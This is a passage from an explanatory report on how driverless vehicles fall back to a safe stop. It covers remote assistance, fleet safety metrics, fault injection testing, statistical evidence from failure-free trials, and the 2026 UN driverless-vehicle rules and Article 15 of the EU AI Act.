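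Extra staff would help, but so would reducing the number of requests. When a blackout darkens hundreds of signals, the cars all request help with much the same problem. In the example, removing 30% of the requests is enough to stop the queue from growing. One assistant could decide that every car in the affected area should treat dark signals as four-way stops. The cars would then request help only at junctions with a further difficulty, such as a police officer directing traffic. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm would have a similar effect if the cars pooled their answers, because an answer for one dark signal would also apply to others that were similar enough.

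An assistant who misjudges one intersection endangers the people there, but a wrong answer applied as a rule across the whole area affects every car at once, much as a single failure stopped Baidu's fleet in Wuhan. The company can reduce this risk by applying the rule to a few cars first and giving it an expiry time. The cars would still have to check each intersection for cross traffic before moving.

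## Testing the fallback and showing that it works

A company can give its cars a default action, a check that keeps that action available and a team of remote assistants, and still not know whether they work together on the road. A low collision rate is not enough evidence that they do, because a vehicle can also achieve one by standing still.

### Reading the measures together

Suppose two fleets of delivery vehicles report these invented figures:

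| Measure | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per million km | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Fallbacks per 1,000 km | 1 | 40 |
| Share of fallbacks with a good reason | 60% | 1.5% |
| Average time to reach the safe state | 12 s | 4 s |
| Average time spent there | 6 min | 10 min |

Fleet B has less than half the other fleet's collision rate. Both fleets make 0.6 necessary fallbacks per 1,000 km, but fleet B adds 39.4 unnecessary ones. Its vehicles stand still for 6.7 hours per 1,000 km, about a sixth of their time on the road if they average 30 km/h while moving. With the costs from the running example, fleet B's lower collision rate saves 300 units per million kilometres, while its extra stops add 195,000.

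Fleet B reaches its safe state sooner because its vehicles stop in their lane, while fleet A's usually drive on to a free space at the kerb. A short time is therefore a good result only if the vehicle also stops in a good place.

The share of fallbacks that were necessary takes the most work to measure, because engineers have to estimate what would have happened if the vehicle had carried on, usually by simulating the rest of the scene. The share also leaves out hazards that should have triggered a fallback and didn't, so a fleet could push it close to 100% by falling back only in the most obvious emergencies. Engineers therefore have to look for those missed hazards too.

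Collisions are too rare to compare the fleets quickly. After 10 million km, fleet A would have had about five collisions and fleet B about two. Two equally safe fleets would split seven collisions at least that unevenly 45% of the time. The difference in fallback rates, however, would be obvious after a few thousand kilometres.

Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, has asked the regulator NHTSA to record with every crash report whether the vehicle had left its operating domain, whether it had started a fallback, whether remote staff were involved and how far the system had driven. It argues that crash counts can't support an informed judgement of safety without the distance driven.

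Regulators are also looking for warning signs that appear before a crash. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, summarises a European Commission paper that tested such indicators on SHRP2, a collection of driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving in about 88% of comparisons. The time left before a collision scored 0.832. However, neither indicator would be much use for judging a fallback. For example, a robotaxi stopped on an elevated road with nothing in front of it would be rated safe on following distance, even if it was dangerous to stop there.

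### Causing failures on purpose

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn that tests of a model's accuracy give limited evidence about the safety of the whole system. Components can lose or distort information each time they pass it on. Engineers therefore need to test the complete loop, from the sensors to the brakes, and they usually have to cause failures themselves because natural ones are rare.

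In fault injection, engineers introduce a chosen fault into a running system and compare the result to the same run without the fault. They can freeze a camera image, delay a message, restart a computer or delete an object from the detector's output. They also vary when the fault starts and how long it lasts. A test that kept the gyroscope's saturation flag set for longer than expected could have exposed the Mars lander Schiaparelli's navigation error before launch.

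Testing 20 faults at ten starting times, for five durations, in 100 street scenes takes 100,000 runs, and most of them will end harmlessly. In 2019, Saurabh Jha and colleagues presented DriveFI, a tool that uses machine learning to predict which faults will be dangerous in which situations. It found 561 safety-critical faults in under four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none. This kind of search helps find faults to repair, but it doesn't give a failure rate because it deliberately picks the worst cases.

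Two of the 2026 studies described earlier also injected faults. In one, Bansal and colleagues' lidar check prevented a crash in all ten runs where the neural network ignored an obstacle in the car's lane, but that result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

Jäger and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each configuration with reversed steering commands, and all succeeded, which supports a failure rate below about 0.3%. But that figure holds only for the simulator, since the real robot strayed far outside its limit with the same settings.

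#### Degraded sensors and recorded incidents

Partial degradation is a harder test than a dead sensor, which almost any monitor can detect. If the scatter of the delivery vehicle's range sensor grows from 0.5 m to 0.75 m, readings that overstate the distance by more than the 1.5 m margin become about 17 times as common. Engineers can increase the noise in small steps to find out whether the vehicle slows down or falls back before the margin becomes too small, and whether it reacts to noise that is still harmless.

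Engineers can also test new software by replaying a recorded incident. The recording preserves details that nobody would have thought to simulate, such as how smoke looks across a lane with no cones. But the recorded scene doesn't change when the software makes a different decision. If the new software brakes at 4 m/s² one second earlier than the original car did, the car should be 2 m further back by the end of that second, but the images still come from the original position. A replay can show when the software would start its fallback, but engineers need a simulator to find out how the fallback would end.

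Engineers can use the same simulator to move the cones, delay the child or add traffic behind the vehicle. Without these variations, they may fix the system only for the recorded case.

Engineers use some of these results to choose the threshold at which a monitor reacts. They then need new cases to measure how well the monitor works, because they fitted the threshold to the old ones.

#### One cause for the whole fleet

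Testing one car at a time would not have shown how much traffic a stoppage like the one in Wuhan can block. To find that out, engineers have to simulate every car in a city, disable something they all use, such as the cloud link or the traffic signals, and include the people who will have to respond.

Suppose 1,000 cars stop at once and crews have to fetch 40 of them, about the same share as in the San Francisco blackout. If ten crews need 40 minutes per car, they will clear the last one after 2 hours and 40 minutes. Heavy traffic would slow them down further. The company can run drills in which real assistants answer requests from simulated cars. The most useful results are the largest number of cars stopped at once and the longest time any car blocks a route for fire engines, since averages per car would hide both.

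### No failures in 3,000 fallbacks

Suppose each fallback fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n fallbacks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, this chance falls to 5% after 2,995 fallbacks. A company with no failures in 3,000 fallbacks can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

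Vehicles that fall back once every 1,000 km must drive 3 million km to produce 3,000 fallbacks. A thousand vehicles that each drive 200 km a day can cover that in 15 days. Allowing for one failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 fallbacks, and allowing for two raises it to about 6,300.

Even a system that is better than the claim can find the test hard to pass. One that fails once in 3,000 fallbacks has only a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true failure rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000. Vehicles that rarely need to fall back also take longer to test. At one fallback every 10,000 km, the test requires 30 million km of driving. A software update may restart the count, unless the company can show that it didn't affect the fallback.

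The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. One power cut caused all 1,593 of Waymo's stops during the San Francisco blackout, so as evidence of how a fleet handles a citywide outage, they are closer to one test than to 1,593. Even ten outages without a serious failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, and no company can wait for ten blackouts before it deploys.

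#### Easy fallbacks and hard ones

Most fallbacks in ordinary driving are easy, with a dry road, a free kerb and working sensors. Suppose only 30 of the 3,000 were hard, such as a camera failure in a tunnel with traffic close behind. Even if all 3,000 succeeded, the failure rate for hard fallbacks could be as high as 9.5%. A vehicle that always managed the easy cases but failed one in 20 hard cases would have a 21% chance of completing all 3,000 without a failure.

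The overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000 also depends on hard cases staying rare. During a flood or a blackout, they might make up half of all fallbacks. The rate could then be almost 1 in 20, even if the easy cases never failed.

It would take 300 million km of ordinary driving to support a rate of 1 in 1,000 for the hard cases alone. Companies therefore create hard cases on test tracks and in simulators. This is much quicker, but the result then depends on which cases someone thought to list. A list written before October 2023 might well have left out a car pulling over with a person underneath it.

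### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version, UN Regulation No. 185, covers official approval of vehicles, and participating countries recognise one another's approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, contains parallel technical requirements under a separate agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory to that agreement should start incorporating all or part of the rules into its own system, or give written notice of why it can't.

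Regulation No. 185 can't take effect before late January 2027. A legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for this regulation.

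The rules require driverless systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and free from unreasonable risk. Consumer Reports accepts this in principle but argues that comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. The drafters deliberately put less weight on strict pass-or-fail tests. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after approval. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe in its operating domain.

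#### The mitigated risk condition

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the regulation sets out when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it should get there or what the final state should be. The proposed guidance describes a complete stop with the parking brake on. Its examples include stopping in the lane, on the shoulder, after leaving a motorway or in the nearest parking space.

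A vehicle that has left its operating domain must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules, according to an SAE proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the condition that a system can attain, given its own limits, from the condition that people should expect, given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. If a car's software can't detect the free shoulder beside it, the car may only be able to stop in its lane, but people should expect it to reach the shoulder. If regulators interpret "aim" as requiring only what the system can attain, a less capable system has an easier requirement to meet.

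ISO 23793-1, a 2024 international standard, classifies stopping manoeuvres by whether they end in a traffic lane or on the shoulder, and sets minimum requirements for controlling the vehicle. It doesn't cover how a vehicle detects that it needs to stop (iTeh Standards, 2024). A car could therefore perform the manoeuvre perfectly on a test track but fail to start it when there is a cloud of smoke ahead.

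#### What counts as enough testing

Manufacturers have to explain in the safety case how the system responds to failures, for example by falling back, using redundant parts or switching off some functions. They must also document the scope and limitations of their simulation tools, according to the amendments in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

How much to test is also a matter of judgement. A European Commission proposal from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), explains what "sufficient" fallback tests are. It encourages manufacturers to justify their choice and number of scenarios, but removes earlier references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size.

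This flexibility is defensible because a fixed number would reward companies for collecting easy fallbacks. But it means one manufacturer could submit 30 successful tests and another 3,000. If the tests were equally difficult, 30 successes would support a failure rate below about 10%, and 3,000 would support a rate below 0.1%. An approval authority that never asks for this calculation may treat the two results as equivalent.

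#### Reports after approval

Once vehicles are in service, manufacturers must promptly notify regulators of critical occurrences, report serious events within a short period and submit periodic reports on wider trends. They must also report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needs. But SAE points out, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the regulation doesn't require a report merely because the vehicle reached that condition in an unsafe place, a term it doesn't define. A conflict with other road users during the manoeuvre doesn't trigger a report under this item either.

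According to a Chinese press account, the cars in Wuhan stopped on elevated roads because their software stopped them. If so, each car may have reached a mitigated risk condition, and the stoppage could have gone unreported under this item alone.

The rules also prohibit unreasonable disruption of traffic. Under British guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a vehicle may cause other drivers to adjust their speed in ordinary interactions, such as when it joins a motorway or slows for a traffic light. These examples don't settle whether fleet B's 40 stops per 1,000 km would be unreasonable, or whether regulators should judge a mass stoppage car by car or as one event.

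The UN working group is already discussing changes. In September 2026, the UK raised questions about the definition of the mitigated risk condition and a vehicle's duties after reaching it. Another British paper, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists requirements without a specific assessment and assessments without a matching requirement. In October, the UK suggested rules for how a vehicle should perform when it doesn't get the remote support it expects, which was Waymo's problem in the San Francisco blackout. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework.

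### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals with fallbacks much more briefly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers can achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include "backup or fail-safe plans", so a fallback is one permitted way to meet the requirement. The article doesn't define a safe final state or limit how often a system may fall back, so a provider could satisfy its wording with a system that stopped as often as fleet B.

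Article 15 doesn't apply directly to robotaxis, because the Act leaves road vehicles to the EU's separate approval laws. The Act calls for the European Commission to take requirements such as those in Article 15 into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws. One existing set of these rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), governs approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles and predates the Act.

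The article could apply directly to a learned controller in an electricity network, like the one Zhang simulated, if the controller serves as a safety component. Its requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amending law took effect on 27 July. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, including safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety legislation.
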